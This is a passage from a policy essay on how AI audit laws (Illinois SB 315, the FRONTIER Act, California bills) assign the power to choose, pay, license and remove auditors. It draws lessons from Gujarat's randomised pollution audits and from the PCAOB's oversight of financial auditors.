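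The bill's sections on verifiers do not stop a developer from dismissing one that criticises it. Fathom, a group that campaigns for this model, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods while the government removes those whose work proves unreliable. Competition could also help developers find a lenient verifier. If each of five licensed verifiers has an independent 20% chance of being too lenient, there is about a 67% chance that at least one is, and a developer that can choose will look for it. A developer assigned a verifier at random would get a lenient one only 20% of the time.

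King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law, so that methods can change as AI does. This flexibility leaves much to the department's judgment. The department would have to decide whether safeguards were adequate to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is a far less definite standard than a limit on soot.

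According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in areas such as auditing. If it passes, it could end the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

### Other ways to choose and pay

California's SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the state's Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a legal defence in lawsuits over harm its model caused. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier. The Attorney General could have withdrawn a certifier's approval. Virginia's HB 797, from 2026, also relies on private verifiers.

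Another California bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and let the public report misconduct. The bill would not require any company to have an audit, and companies that wanted one would still choose and pay the auditor. A register that takes complaints is a modest check on auditors, but Illinois does not have one.

A *clearinghouse*, an office that stands between developers and auditors, could come closer to Gujarat's design. A proposal at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, would create one for AI. If a clearinghouse followed Gujarat closely, it would collect money from developers, set the fees, assign the auditors and decide which of them to keep. Developers would then pay for their audits but have no power over the auditors. SB 315 already makes large developers share the state's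 costs of running the law, so Illinois could collect audit fees in a similar way.

The people who rely on an audit could pay for it. Credit ratings offer some evidence on this, because investors pay some rating agencies and the rated companies pay others. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of one agency of each kind, in which their ratings of the same firms differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. But few customers would pay for an AI audit if they could read someone else's copy for free, and the public would learn little if only paying customers could read it.

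The designs differ mainly in who holds four powers:

| Design | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses | Who can remove the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed cost | The regulator | The regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Nobody | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Presumably the developer | Department of Commerce | The department, by revoking the licence; apparently also the developer |
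| California SB 813, 2025 version | The developer, if it wants certification | Presumably the developer | Attorney General | The Attorney General, by withdrawing approval; the developer could also go elsewhere |
| California AB 1405 | The audited company | The audited company | A state agency enrols auditors | The audited company |
| Clearinghouse on Gujarat's model | The clearinghouse | Developers, through a shared fund | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse |

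### Too few auditors, too many secrets

Finding qualified auditors will be difficult under any of these designs. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. Developers also compete for the same experts and can usually pay them more.

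A legal requirement guarantees demand for the work, which should attract people to it, and Illinois has allowed about 18 months for this. The FRONTIER Act would also let a verifier hire outside specialists while remaining responsible for the result. But a shortage of qualified firms weakens random assignment. If there are only three, a developer knows it will get one of them and can cultivate good relations with all three.

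Developers' need for secrecy is a better reason to handle their information carefully than to let them choose their auditors. An auditor assigned by a clearinghouse can work in the same locked room, under the same confidentiality agreement, as one the developer hires. Developers could reasonably ask for the right to reject an auditor that also works for a competitor. But they should have to give a reason, and someone else should decide whether it is good enough. Otherwise, they could keep rejecting auditors until they got one they wanted.

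The cost of an audit seems manageable for the companies these laws cover. A $1 million audit would cost a developer at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold 0.2% of its revenue, and the largest companies a far smaller share. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300, mostly by reducing the harm from pollution. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI yet, because it would depend on how often an audit prevents a catastrophe.

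The risk of lawsuits also deters would-be auditors, since a single disaster could bankrupt a small firm. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection may be necessary to get anyone to do the work, but a verifier that was merely careless could lose its licence and still not have to compensate the victims.

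### Who checks the body at the top

Under licensing, a developer that can't pressure its auditor may instead lobby the office that licenses auditors, or offer its officials jobs. The office may also hesitate to revoke a licence if few other auditors could take over the work.

The US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the Enron scandal to check financial auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the PCAOB registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine or bar them. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. These rates probably overstate how common the problem is, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky.

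Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff undermined the PCAOB's inspections by obtaining confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect and improving those files before the inspectors arrived. Current and former PCAOB employees helped them get the lists. An auditor in Gujarat would have had a similar advantage if he had known which plants the colleges would visit. The scheme came to light after someone inside KPMG reported it, and in 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and other misconduct.

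The US Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the PCAOB, appoints its board and can dismiss its members, and Congress supervises the Commission. The Commission can use this power to remove members who do their job badly, but it could also use it to put pressure on competent ones. When the Commission removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, two commissioners objected to how it did so.

The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. The office could criticise the Department of Commerce but couldn't license or remove a verifier. State attorneys general could also request the verifiers' reports. Because the attorneys general belong to different parties and answer to different voters, a developer would find it harder to influence all of them than a single department.

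In Gujarat, engineering colleges made the final checks. They repeated the auditors' readings and later took most of the measurements in the final survey, so the evidence that pollution fell also depends on them. There are good reasons to believe them. They reported many violations that plants would have preferred to hide, and if they had understated pollution equally at all plants, the comparison between the two systems would still have favoured the new one. But Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors. Someone would have to repeat some of the colleges' readings to detect this.
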